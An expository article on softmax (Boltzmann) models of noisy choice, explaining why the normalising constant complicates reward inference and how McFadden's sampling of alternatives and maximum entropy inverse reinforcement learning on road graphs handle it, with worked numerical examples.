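# Softmax (Boltzmann) models of noisy agents and the problem of the normalising constant

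## The softmax model of a noisy agent and its normalising constant

A softmax, or Boltzmann, model describes an agent that tends to choose better options but does not always choose the best one. Each option has a reward, a number for how much the agent wants it, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. Economists call it the logit model, and Train (2003) describes it in the textbook chapter *Logit* as by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice among discrete options. Robotics researchers use it to model people who demonstrate a task imperfectly.

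An observer can use the model to predict an agent's choices from known rewards, or to infer the rewards from observed choices, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. The normalising constant makes this inference difficult. It is a sum over everything the agent could have done, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum changes with the reward that the observer is testing, and when the options are routes, motions or texts, it can have far more terms than any computer can add.

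### The formula

The option set contains everything the agent could have chosen. Write R(x) for the reward of option x and β (beta) for the rationality parameter, a number from zero upwards that multiplies every reward. The model is then

P(x) = exp(βR(x)) / Z, with Z = the sum of exp(βR(x′)) over all options x′.

exp(u) means e to the power u, where e is about 2.718. The exponential is always positive, so every option has a nonzero probability, and it turns sums into products: exp(u + v) = exp(u) × exp(v). We call exp(βR(x)) the weight of option x. Z, which physicists call the partition function, is the sum of the weights of all the options.

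If two options have rewards 1 and 0, then at β = 1 their weights are 2.72 and 1, Z is 3.72, and the agent picks the better one with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.993 at β = 5 and falls to 0.5 at β = 0, where both weights equal 1. Bierlaire derives the general limits in a course note, *Derivation of the logit model*. All options become equally likely as β falls to zero, while the best option's probability approaches 1 as β grows without limit. If several options tie for best, they share that probability equally.

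When the options form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) consider a person who guides a robot arm by hand through a task. The options are all the trajectories the arm could have followed, and the reward depends on unknown parameters θ (theta), such as how much the person cares about a cup's height or tilt. The reward is therefore written R(x, θ), and the normalising constant becomes a function of θ, written Z(θ).

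Adding the same number to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences in reward affect behaviour.

### Where the exponential comes from

Softmax is one of many formulas that give better options a higher probability. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone picks tea three times as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, the ratio should stay at three when milk is added to the menu.

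To get from the rule to the exponential, suppose also that the odds depend only on the difference in reward, through some increasing function ψ (psi), so that P(x)/P(y) = ψ(R(x) − R(y)). Now take three options, with x ahead of y by d₁ and y ahead of z by d₂. The odds of x over y, times the odds of y over z, must equal the odds of x over z. Hence

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The function ψ has to turn sums into products. If a one-point difference in reward gives odds of 3 to 1, a two-point difference must give 9 to 1 and a half-point difference √3 to 1. The same reasoning fixes ψ at every fraction, and because ψ is increasing, those values determine it everywhere else. So ψ(d) = exp(βd), where β is the natural logarithm of the odds for a one-point difference, about 1.1 in this case.

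The argument needs at least three options, because with only two there are no comparisons to chain together and many other increasing functions would work as well. It also depends on Luce's rule, which fails when some options are near-copies of others.

A different derivation starts from an agent that wants high reward but also gains from keeping its choice spread out. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), where q is any set of choice probabilities. It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all options are equally likely. Suppose the agent picks q to maximise

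expected reward + (1/β) × entropy.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the answer follows without any calculus. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives R(x) = (log P(x) + log Z)/β. Substitute this into the objective, and for every q it becomes

(1/β) × (log Z − KL(q‖P)).

KL(q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/P(x)) under q. It measures how far q lies from P, and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore largest when q is the softmax distribution P, where it equals log Z divided by β. In the two-option case at β = 1, the objective is 1 for always taking the better option, 1.19 for tossing a coin, and 1.31 (log 3.72) for softmax choice.

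*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) argues that spread is worth something to an agent because narrowing down a choice takes work. It models deliberation as a search in which the agent draws candidates at random until one lands in a target set. It assumes that the work depends only on the probability of hitting the target, falls as this probability rises, and adds up when the agent searches in stages. Because the probabilities of successive stages multiply while the work adds, the work satisfies the inverse of Luce's functional equation and must be a logarithm of the probability.

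In Ortega and colleagues' model, the agent starts with a prior policy, the choice probabilities it would have without deliberating. It maximises expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from that prior. The optimal choice probabilities are the prior ones multiplied by exp(βR(x)) and divided by a new Z. If the prior is uniform, this is the plain softmax model. Their inverse temperature, β here, sets how the agent weighs reward against information, so they call it a rationality parameter. Language-model training uses the same objective, with a reference model as the prior policy and a KL weight λ (lambda) equal to 1/β. Dymetman and many papers on language models write β for this λ, so a large β in their notation means that the agent stays close to its reference.

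A third way to derive the softmax model is to add random noise to each reward and have the agent choose the option with the largest total. Noise drawn independently from the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that no other independent, identically distributed noise gives softmax probabilities for both two-option and three-option choices.

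None of this yet covers an agent that acts over many steps, which is how reinforcement learning uses the softmax. There the value of an action includes what the agent can expect afterwards, and algorithms often add an entropy bonus at every step. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asked which principles would force that whole arrangement. The paper keeps ordinary expected-utility reasoning for chance events in the environment and sets separate conditions for the moments at which the agent itself chooses:

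- A better action has a higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu it belongs to.
- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

Pitis proves that, with three or more actions and a discount on future reward, an agent meets these conditions if and only if, for some positive β, it chooses by softmax, maximises expected value plus 1/β times entropy, and values each menu at log Z divided by β. Applying the last formula at every state gives the soft Bellman equation, the recursion that many reinforcement-learning algorithms solve. The probability of choosing action x is P(x) = 1 − exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much the menu's value falls when x is removed. For example, at β = 1, a menu of two actions, each worth 0, is worth log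 2, or about 0.69. Removing one loses 0.69, so its probability is 1 − exp(−0.69), or one half, as expected for two equally good actions.

The part of the theorem about probabilities is Luce's argument again. Pitis adds the entropy bonus, which rests largely on the condition about lost value, and the paper calls that condition a strong assumption. Pitis also offers the axioms as rules for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people, so the theorem is not evidence that people choose this way. It does give log Z a meaning beyond normalisation, because log Z divided by β is what the whole option set is worth to an agent of this kind.

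### Predicting without Z, inferring with it

Much of what one might want from the model needs no Z at all. In the odds between two options the constant cancels:

P(x)/P(y) = exp(β(R(x) − R(y))).

An agent can behave as the softmax model describes without knowing the normalising constant Z, and it can be simulated without Z too. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws options by a random walk that compares the current option with one proposed alternative at a time, so it needs only the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels. Ortega and colleagues describe a simpler procedure. The agent draws a candidate from the prior policy, accepts it with probability exp(β(R(x) − R\*)), where R\* is the highest attainable reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted options follow the softmax model exactly. In their simulation with a million candidate policies, the number the agent had to inspect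 grew roughly in proportion to β. The size of the set made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad policies stayed the same.

An observer who wants to infer the reward has a harder problem, because each reward function has its own Z and the observer compares two reward functions by how probable each makes the same choice. Suppose an agent with β = 1 picks the first of three options, and the observer is considering two hypotheses about the rewards.

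| Hypothesis | Rewards of the three options | Weight of option one | Z | Probability of option one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 7.39 | 22.17 | 0.33 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 2.72 | 4.72 | 0.58 |

The raw weights favour A by 2.7 to 1, but the probabilities favour B by 1.7 to 1. The probabilities give the correct comparison because an indifferent agent, as under A, would choose option one by chance one time in three, while under B option one is the only option the agent wants.

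An observer who ignores Z will come to favour whichever reward function gives the highest rewards across all the options. A gives every option a higher reward than B does, so the raw weights favour A whatever the agent chooses. More data make the error larger. After ten choices of option one in a row, the raw weights favour A by about 22,000 to 1, while the probabilities favour B by about 240 to 1. Since only differences in reward affect behaviour, rewards of 100, 100, 100 describe the same agent as A, yet after a single choice of option one their raw weight would exceed B's by a factor of e to the power 99.

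Dividing by Z compares the observed choice with the agent's other options. A high reward for that choice is weak evidence if many of the alternatives would have earned as much. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the observer can safely drop Z when it is the same for every θ, since it then cancels from the comparison. In the table, Z is nearly five times larger under A than under B, and that difference reverses the conclusion. The word "constant" can mislead here, because Z is constant across options but not across reward functions. For this reason, Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, suggest that the physicists' term "partition function" is better.

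### How the constant responds to reward and to β

Fitting a reward function usually means adjusting θ step by step until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For one observed choice x, the quantity to increase is the log-likelihood,

log P(x | θ) = βR(x, θ) − log Z(θ).

The left-hand term of the difference is easy to compute. If the reward of a single option rises by a tiny amount, only that option's weight changes, and log Z rises by β times the option's probability times that amount. Pitis derives the same result for menus, showing that a menu's value rises with an action's value at a rate equal to the action's probability.

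A change in θ alters the rewards of many options at once, so the effects add up. The gradient of log Z, meaning its rate of change in each component of θ, is β times the average gradient of the reward, with each option counted according to its probability under the model. Therefore

gradient of log P(x | θ) = β × (gradient of R(x, θ) − its expectation under the model).

Each step of the fit raises the reward of what the agent did and lowers the reward of what the current model expected it to do. The fit is finished when the two balance. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a cup's distance from the table and its tilt, the gradient is β times the difference between the observed and expected features. The best-fitting θ, if there is one, then makes the model reproduce the average features of the observed behaviour. Dymetman proves, again from the fact that KL divergence is never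 negative, that a member of the model family that matches these averages is the closest one to the data.

The formula replaces Z with an expectation, which is still a sum over every option, but one can estimate it from a sample because it is an average. MCMC can generate the sample using only ratios of weights. This saves computation, but each new θ requires drawing new samples or reweighting old ones, and a random walk over a large option set may take a long time to reach the options that contribute most to the average.

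The same reasoning gives the response to β. Increasing β slightly, with the rewards held still, raises log Z at a rate equal to the expected reward:

derivative of log Z in β = the sum of P(x)R(x) over all options.

Under hypothesis B, the expected reward at β = 1 is 0.58. Increasing β from 1 to 1.01 raises log Z from 1.5514 to 1.5572, an increase of 0.0058, as the formula predicts. At β = 0 every weight equals 1, so Z is the number of options. If we can count the options and estimate the agent's average reward at a series of β values from zero upwards, we can therefore estimate log Z by adding its increase at each step to its value at β = 0.

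The derivative of a choice's log-likelihood with respect to β is R(x) minus the expected reward under the model. A choice with a reward above that expectation is therefore evidence for a higher β, and one with a reward below it is evidence for a lower β.

### What choices cannot reveal

β and the reward enter the model only as a product. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 at β = 2 and rewards of 2, 0, 0 at β = 1 give identical probabilities for every option, so no quantity of choices can tell them apart. An agent that cares a great deal and chooses carelessly looks the same as one that cares less and chooses with more care.

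Bierlaire notes that in economists' models, where the reward is a weighted sum of attributes such as price and travel time, the data identify only the products of the scale parameter and the weights. The common practice is to set the scale to 1 and estimate the weights. Bierlaire warns that the scale is still part of the model under this convention, which matters when someone later applies the fitted model in a particular context. Others leave β free and fix the size of the reward instead, for instance by requiring the vector θ to have length one.

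Pitis concludes that a claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model against a reward learned from people's preferences, the scale of that reward and the KL weight λ matter only through their ratio, so searching over both is redundant.

### Two constants in one inference

An observer often wants more than a single best guess at θ. Bayes' theorem gives a probability for every candidate reward function, the posterior, from the observed choice and the probabilities P(θ) that the observer held beforehand:

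P(θ | x) = (exp(βR(x, θ)) / Z(θ)) × P(θ) / P(x).

This expression contains two normalising constants. Z(θ) is the sum of the weights of all the options under one reward function. P(x) is the sum of P(x | θ) × P(θ) over all the reward functions, where x is the option the agent took. In the three-option example, with the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, P(x) is the average of 0.33 and 0.58, about 0.45, and the posterior probability of B is 0.63. Both sums are easy to compute with three options and two hypotheses.

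When θ ranges over a continuum of many dimensions, P(x) is usually out of reach, but statisticians have long known how to avoid it. They run MCMC over reward functions. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the standard version, proposes a new value θ′ and decides whether to move there from θ by looking at the ratio of their posterior probabilities. With proposals that are as likely in one direction as in the other, this ratio is

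(exp(βR(x, θ′)) P(θ′)) / (exp(βR(x, θ)) P(θ)) × Z(θ) / Z(θ′).

P(x) cancels because it does not depend on θ, but the two values of Z remain, and the algorithm needs their ratio at every step. A random walk over rewards therefore cannot avoid Z through cancellation, although a random walk over options can.

Murray and colleagues called such a posterior doubly intractable because MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here each step already requires an infeasible computation. Later authors mostly explain the term by the two normalising constants. *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) applies it where there is a constant that depends on the parameters, Z(θ), in addition to the posterior's usual constant. For Hoegerman and Losey, the robot must normalise both over the trajectories the person could have shown and over the rewards the person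 could have in mind.

*A correlated pseudo-marginal approach to doubly intractable problems* (2022) uses the Ising model to show how hard Z can be to compute. The Ising model represents a magnet as a square grid in which every site points up or down. On a grid with L sites to a side, Z has 2 to the power L² terms. With ten sites to a side, that is about 10³⁰ terms, and the algorithm would have to sum them all for every θ it considered.

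The algorithm can still run with an approximation to the ratio of constants, but Murray and colleagues point out that the chain then no longer converges to the correct posterior. They had earlier conjectured that no feasible MCMC scheme does so for a broad class of models. The exceptions they describe need exact samples from the model, which can be drawn only for some option sets. Estimating only the best-fitting θ avoids the need for P(x), but each step of the search still requires Z(θ) or the expectation that replaces it in the gradient.

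## Choosing a home: fitting the model from a sample of the alternatives

A household looking for a home in a large city can choose among thousands. To fit a softmax model to that choice, an analyst needs Z(θ), the total weight of all those homes, at every θ tried during fitting. The analyst must also know the price, size, age and distance to work of every home the household turned down.

In 1978 the economist Daniel McFadden showed, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, that a few homes per household are enough to fit the model. For each household, the analyst draws a small set D that contains the home it chose and some that it did not. The analyst then calculates the probability of that choice given that D was drawn, which has the softmax form with a sum over D in place of Z.

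### How Z cancels

Let C be the full option set and i the chosen home, and let β be 1, as is usual in economics. Let π(D|j) be the probability of drawing the set D if the household had chosen home j. The analyst can calculate π(D|j) because they design the sampling procedure. McFadden left the proof to a longer version of the paper, but *Endogeneity and Sampling of Alternatives in Spatial Choice Models* (Guevara-Cue, 2010) works through it.

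Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the household chose i, given that the analyst drew D:

P(i|D) = π(D|i) P(i) / (sum over all j in C of π(D|j) P(j)).

The sum still covers the whole city. But D always contains the chosen home, so π(D|j) is zero for every home j outside D, and only the homes in D remain:

P(i|D) = π(D|i) P(i) / (sum over j in D of π(D|j) P(j)).

Now substitute the softmax formula, P(j) = exp(R(j, θ)) / Z(θ):

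P(i|D) = (π(D|i) exp(R(i, θ)) / Z(θ)) / (sum over j in D of π(D|j) exp(R(j, θ)) / Z(θ)).

Z(θ) divides the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

P(i|D) = π(D|i) exp(R(i, θ)) / (sum over j in D of π(D|j) exp(R(j, θ))).

Since π(D|j) is the exponential of its own logarithm, this is the same as

P(i|D) = exp(R(i, θ) + log π(D|i)) / (sum over j in D of exp(R(j, θ) + log π(D|j))).

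The result is a softmax over D in which each home's reward carries a correction, log π(D|j). The analyst chooses the θ that makes the observed choices most probable under this formula. This estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true θ as the number of households grows, provided the homes differ enough to distinguish one θ from another. Because KL divergence is never negative, the average log-probability of the choices from any set D is highest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and the true θ achieves this for every D.

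### Which samples will do

McFadden's theorem requires a condition he called positive conditioning. If the sampling procedure can produce D when the household chooses one home in D, it must also be able to produce D when the household chooses any other home in D. Suppose an analyst always paired the chosen home with the next cheaper one on the market. The more expensive home in each pair would always be the chosen one, so its P(i|D) would equal 1 whatever θ was, and the data would carry no information about the reward.

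Uniform conditioning is the stronger condition that π(D|j) is the same for every home j in D. The correction then multiplies every term by the same number and cancels, leaving an ordinary softmax over D. Simple random sampling satisfies this condition. In an example from Guevara (2026), *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, the analyst keeps the chosen alternative and adds two of the other nine at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so π(D|j) is 1/36 whichever of the three the person chose.

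Other procedures satisfy only the weaker condition. In one of McFadden's examples, the analyst keeps the chosen home and draws one home at random from every other community. Then π(D|j) is proportional to the number of homes in j's community, so the correction is the logarithm of that number plus a constant.

If an analyst leaves the chosen home out of the denominator, the ratio is no longer a probability and can exceed 1. This is a version of the error of ignoring Z. Guevara-Cue considers an attribute that is positive for the chosen home and negative for every sampled alternative. The ratio then rises without limit as the weight on that attribute grows, so the search for the best θ may never end.

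### A worked example

Analysts often sample likely homes at a higher rate, because a random draw from a whole city consists mostly of homes the household would never have chosen. Suppose 20 homes are near a household's workplace and 180 are far from it, and the reward is θ for a near home and 0 for a far one. The analyst samples each unchosen home independently, with probability 0.1 if it is near and 0.01 if it is far.

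*Practical solutions for sampling alternatives in large-scale models* (Daly, Hess and Dekker, 2014) uses a simple form of the correction for independent sampling. Let q be the probability of sampling home j. If the household had chosen j, then j would certainly be in D, so π(D|j) lacks the factor q that j would otherwise contribute. So π(D|j) equals 1/q times a number that is the same for every home in D. The correction is −log q, which amounts to dividing each home's weight by its own q.

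Say the household chose a near home, and the draw added two more near homes and two far ones.

| Home | q | Weight, θ = 0 | Weight, θ = 1 | Weight/q, θ = 0 | Weight/q, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (near, chosen) | 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 | 10 | 27.2 |
| 2 (near) | 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 | 10 | 27.2 |
| 3 (near) | 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 | 10 | 27.2 |
| 4 (far) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 (far) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
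| Sum | | 5 | 10.15 | 230 | 281.5 |
| Probability of home 1 | | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.043 | 0.097 |

With all 200 homes in the denominator, the choice is 2.32 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0. The corrected sample gives a ratio of 2.22, and the uncorrected sample gives only 1.34. Near homes make up three of the five homes in the sample but only one in ten in the city, so choosing one seems unremarkable without the correction.

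Adding more households does not remove the error in the uncorrected model. If households do not care about distance, the true θ is 0 and one in ten will choose a near home, but more than 40% of the homes in the sampled sets will be near. The uncorrected model can fit this only with a negative θ, and its estimate converges to −log 10, or about −2.3. McFadden notes that an unmodified fit can still be useful if the model has a separate parameter for each class of homes. Those parameters absorb the effect of the sampling, so the analyst has to interpret them with care. Here the analyst could recover θ by adding 2.3 to the estimate.

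### Z avoided, not estimated

The last two sums in the table would be poor estimates of Z, which is 200 at θ = 0 and 234 at θ = 1. Because D always contains the chosen home, the sum at θ = 0 averages 290 over many indifferent households, 45% too high. The estimate of θ still converges to the right value, because the derivation uses the sum as the exact normalising constant for a smaller problem, that of predicting which home in D the household chose.

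For the same reason, D can be tiny. One of McFadden's examples pairs the chosen home with a single other home. With enough households, this works even if the city has a million homes. If an analyst instead estimates Z directly by sampling, any error in the estimate carries over into θ. Predicting demand across the whole city still requires Z, but only once, at the final θ.

### The price in precision

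Dekker, Bansal and Huo (2025) explain in *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* that sampling the alternatives loses information about θ. The data carry information about θ only through the differences in reward between the chosen option and each alternative, and a sampled set contains fewer of these differences.

Nerella and Bhat (2004), in *A Numerical Analysis of the Effect of Sampling of Alternatives*, measured the loss of accuracy from sampling on simulated data with 750 choices among 200 alternatives. They fitted five coefficients using random samples of the alternatives, ten times for each sample size, and compared the results with a fit to the full set. They did the same for the mixed logit, a model in which tastes vary from person to person. The table gives the average percentage error in the coefficients.

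| Alternatives sampled | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (softmax) | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Mixed logit | 24.6 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Nerella and Bhat recommend sampling at least an eighth of the alternatives for the logit, and preferably a quarter. With a million homes, an eighth would be 125,000, which would defeat the purpose of sampling. Their results also give little support for a rule stated as a fraction. When they repeated the exercise with 100 alternatives, samples of 5, 10 and 25 gave errors of 6.9%, 5.2% and 4.2%, slightly worse than samples of the same sizes drawn from 200. The size of the sample seems to matter more than the share of the full set it covers. Guevara-Cue reached a similar conclusion for a more complex model, where samples of the same size did about as well with a million alternatives as with a thousand.

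Choosing the sample well helps more when some options are much more likely than others. Daly and colleagues simulated trips to 100 destinations and sampled each destination roughly in proportion to its probability. A sample of about one-sixth of the destinations covered about 30% of the expected choices when travel time mattered little, and about 90% when it mattered a lot. Analysts don't know these probabilities before fitting the model, so in practice they take the sampling rates from earlier studies.

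The method also helps an observer who wants a posterior over θ. With the sampled formula as the likelihood, the ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′) that blocks the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm becomes a ratio of short sums over the sampled sets. The result approximates the full posterior, because sampling loses some information. Dekker and colleagues prove that McFadden's correction minimises the expected loss of information about θ for a given sampling procedure, however few choices there are. This guarantee holds on average over the choices and sets that might have occurred. Correcting for the loss in one particular sample would require the full sum.

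### Models in which Z does not cancel

The first line of the derivation holds for any model of choice, but the cancellation relies on Luce's rule, that the odds between two options do not depend on the others. Two homes in D share the factor 1/Z only because the homes outside D affect both probabilities in the same proportion.

McFadden doubted that housing choices follow the rule, because homes in the same community tend to share features that the analyst does not observe. The same paper introduced a wider family of models that relaxes the rule, now often called multivariate extreme value models. One of these, the nested logit, groups homes by community. In this model, the odds of choosing a home in one community over a home in another depend on a sum over all the homes in each community, including those not sampled.

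Guevara and Ben-Akiva (2013), in *Sampling of alternatives in Multivariate Extreme Value (MEV) models*, extended McFadden's method to this family, using an approach from Guevara-Cue's thesis. Any model in the family can be written as a softmax with an extra term in each home's reward. The overall Z then cancels as before, but in the nested logit the extra term contains the sum over the home's community. The analyst has to estimate this sum from the sampled homes, dividing each home's weight by the number of times it is expected to appear in the sample. Guevara-Cue's consistency proof therefore requires the number of sampled homes per household to grow with the number of households, unless the sample comes to include every home. McFadden's original method has no such requirement.

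Guevara-Cue tried the method on 63 households and 11,501 dwellings in and around Lisbon, with ten homes in each sampled set. One parameter measures how similar the homes in two suburban municipalities are to one another. Its estimate was 1.33 with the full set of homes, 1.39 with a sample and the estimated sum, and 5.48 with a sum over only the sampled homes. Sampling cut the computation from 363 seconds to 11. The comparison is rough because there were so few households, and the standard error on the 5.48 was about 3.

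The chosen home is always in D, so how often a home appears there depends on the choice probabilities the analyst is trying to estimate. Daly and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the sum from a sample drawn without regard to the choice, and they simplify the formulas so that existing software can handle them. In simulations with samples of about one-twelfth of the alternatives, the bias in their logit and nested logit estimates averaged 1.6%.

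In the mixed logit, choice probabilities are averages over many softmax models, one for each possible set of tastes. Each model has its own Z, so no common factor can cancel. Guevara and Ben-Akiva (2013), in *Sampling of alternatives in Logit Mixture models*, show that their solution can reduce in practice to a "naïve" one, which puts McFadden's corrected softmax inside the average. Nerella and Bhat had already used this approach with random samples, and their errors were large when the samples were small. Dekker and colleagues point out that a common Bayesian method estimates each person's tastes explicitly. Given those tastes, the person's choice follows an ordinary softmax, so McFadden's correction is enough.

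### Past choices as the sample

The derivation assumes that the analyst knows the full option set and samples from it for convenience. Often, though, the analyst does not know which options a person considered. Guevara studies using in their place the current choice and the person's earlier choices, which travel cards and shop scanners now record.

Guevara treats the past choices as a sample the person has drawn from the unknown set. Options the person tends to choose are more likely to enter the sample, so the correction should depend on the unknown choice probabilities. Guevara replaces each probability with the share of occasions on which the person chose that option, which makes the correction the same for every option, so it cancels. The proof requires conditions to stay the same from one choice to the next and the number of past choices to grow without limit. By then the past choices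 would include everything the person considers, so in practice the method's performance with only a few past choices matters more.

In Guevara's simulation, 1,000 people each considered ten of 100 options, and the test was whether the fit recovered the ratio of two coefficients. Assuming that people considered all 100 gave an error of 32%. Using five past choices instead reduced the error to 4.6%, and using twenty reduced it to 0.8%. When the options' attributes changed between occasions, five past choices gave an error of 13%, and it took forty to reduce the error to 1%. With forty, three-quarters of the people had chosen every option they considered.

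The coefficients themselves were further off than their ratio. With five past choices and fixed attributes, a coefficient with a true value of 0.5 was estimated at 0.185, which Guevara attributes to the small size of the sets. The method recovered how people trade one attribute against another, but it made their choices look far more random than they were.

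## Drivers' routes: summing over every path exactly

A driver crossing a city has far more options than a household choosing a home. A square grid of streets measuring 30 blocks by 30 has about 10¹⁷ routes from one corner to the opposite one that never head backwards. An observer can still compute Z over all of them exactly, in a few thousand arithmetic steps, because the routes share the same 1,860 street segments.

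Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this fact in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In their model, each road segment has features, such as speed limit and number of lanes, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights θ. A route's reward R is the sum of its segments' rewards. With β set to 1, the probability of a route is exp(R)/Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(R) over every route to the same destination.

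### Why maximum entropy

The model takes its name from the way Ziebart and colleagues derived it. They wanted a probability distribution over routes that reproduces the average features of the observed trips, but many distributions do that. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals with one trip that goes in circles and others that all avoid interstates and bridges.

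To rule out such solutions, they chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. This distribution is the softmax. A softmax maximises expected reward plus entropy, and all the matching distributions have the same expected reward because the reward is linear in the features. The softmax that matches the averages must therefore have the highest entropy of them.

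### The recursion on a small road graph

Write Z(s) for the total weight of all routes from junction s to the destination. Every such route consists of one road out of s followed by a route from the far end of that road. Since the exponential turns sums into products,

Z(s) = the sum over roads out of s of exp(reward of the road) × Z(far end),

with Z = 1 at the destination.

Five junctions, A to E, are joined by seven one-way roads, with travel times in minutes: A→B (1), A→C (2), B→C (1), B→D (2), C→D (1), C→E (3) and D→E (1). A driver starts at A and wants to reach E. The reward of each road is −θ times its travel time, with θ = log 2, so each extra minute halves a route's weight. The backward pass starts at E.

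| Junction | Calculation | Z |
|---|---|---|
| E | destination | 1 |
| D | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 | 3/8 |
| B | 1/2 × 3/8 + 1/4 × 1/2 | 5/16 |
| A | 1/2 × 5/16 + 1/4 × 3/8 | 1/4 |

This graph is small enough to check by listing the routes. Their weights also add up to 1/4. (The last column belongs to a rival model, described below.)

| Route | Minutes | Weight | Probability | Probability, junction model |
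|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| A-B-D-E | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A-C-D-E | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A-B-C-E | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| A-C-E | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The backward pass also gives the probability of each turn, which is the road's weight times Z at its far end, divided by Z at its near end. At A the driver goes to B with probability 5/8 and to C with probability 3/8. At B the driver goes to C with probability 3/5, and at C the driver goes to D with probability 2/3.

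A forward pass through the graph then computes the probability that the driver reaches each node. The driver reaches B with probability 5/8, C with probability 3/8 + 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4, and D with probability 5/8 × 2/5 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4. Multiplying each road's minutes by the probability of using it and adding the results gives an expected trip of 4.25 minutes, the same as the average over the five listed routes.

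The gradient is the difference between the observed features and these expected features. Suppose the observer sees ten trips, nine of four minutes and one of five, averaging 4.1 minutes. At θ = log 2, the expected trip takes 4.25 minutes, so the driver dislikes delay more than this θ implies, and the fit raises θ. It stops at θ = log 6, about 1.79, where the expected trip also takes 4.1 minutes. Ziebart and colleagues note that the fitting problem is convex when every action has only one possible outcome, so the search cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

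The method depends on a finite set of junctions and on a reward that adds up road by road. A robot arm moves through continuous space, which has no finite set of junctions.

### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible turns, and 22 features described the roads and turns on a route. They discarded trips that were too short, too noisy or too full of loops, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips, giving each model the origin and destination.

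They compared four alternatives. The first predicted the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the observed route better than all others by a margin. It uses no probabilities, so it has no Z. The third applied a softmax at each junction, and the fourth took the third's learned weights and predicted the route that scored best under them.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at 90% or more | Average log-probability |
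|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Junction softmax | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Junction softmax, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure. Its lead over the next-best model in predicting the single most likely route was small, about one percentage point of distance. Its advantage was larger in the probabilities it gave to observed routes. If the logarithms are natural, it made a typical observed route about 2.9 times as probable as the junction model did.

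In these experiments, however, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model by summing over only a fixed class of reasonably good routes, to save time and limit loops.

The constants also help predict where a driver is going. If a taxi has travelled from A to B, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z from B to it, divided by Z from A to it. The ratio of the two constants is low when B is out of the way.

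### One constant per route or one per junction

The junction model in these comparisons gives each turn a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that starts with it. It needs only a small sum at each junction, but it gives strange probabilities for whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same road. A softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of one third, but the junction model gives one half to the route that begins on its own road and a quarter to each of the other two. The junction model's probabilities also change for the return journey.

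The small road graph shows the same fault, which computer scientists call label bias. In the last column of its table, the three four-minute routes have three different probabilities, and the five-minute route A-C-E is as likely as the four-minute route A-B-C-D-E. Each route is compared only with those that branch off at the same junction, so a part of the map with many branches gets too little probability.

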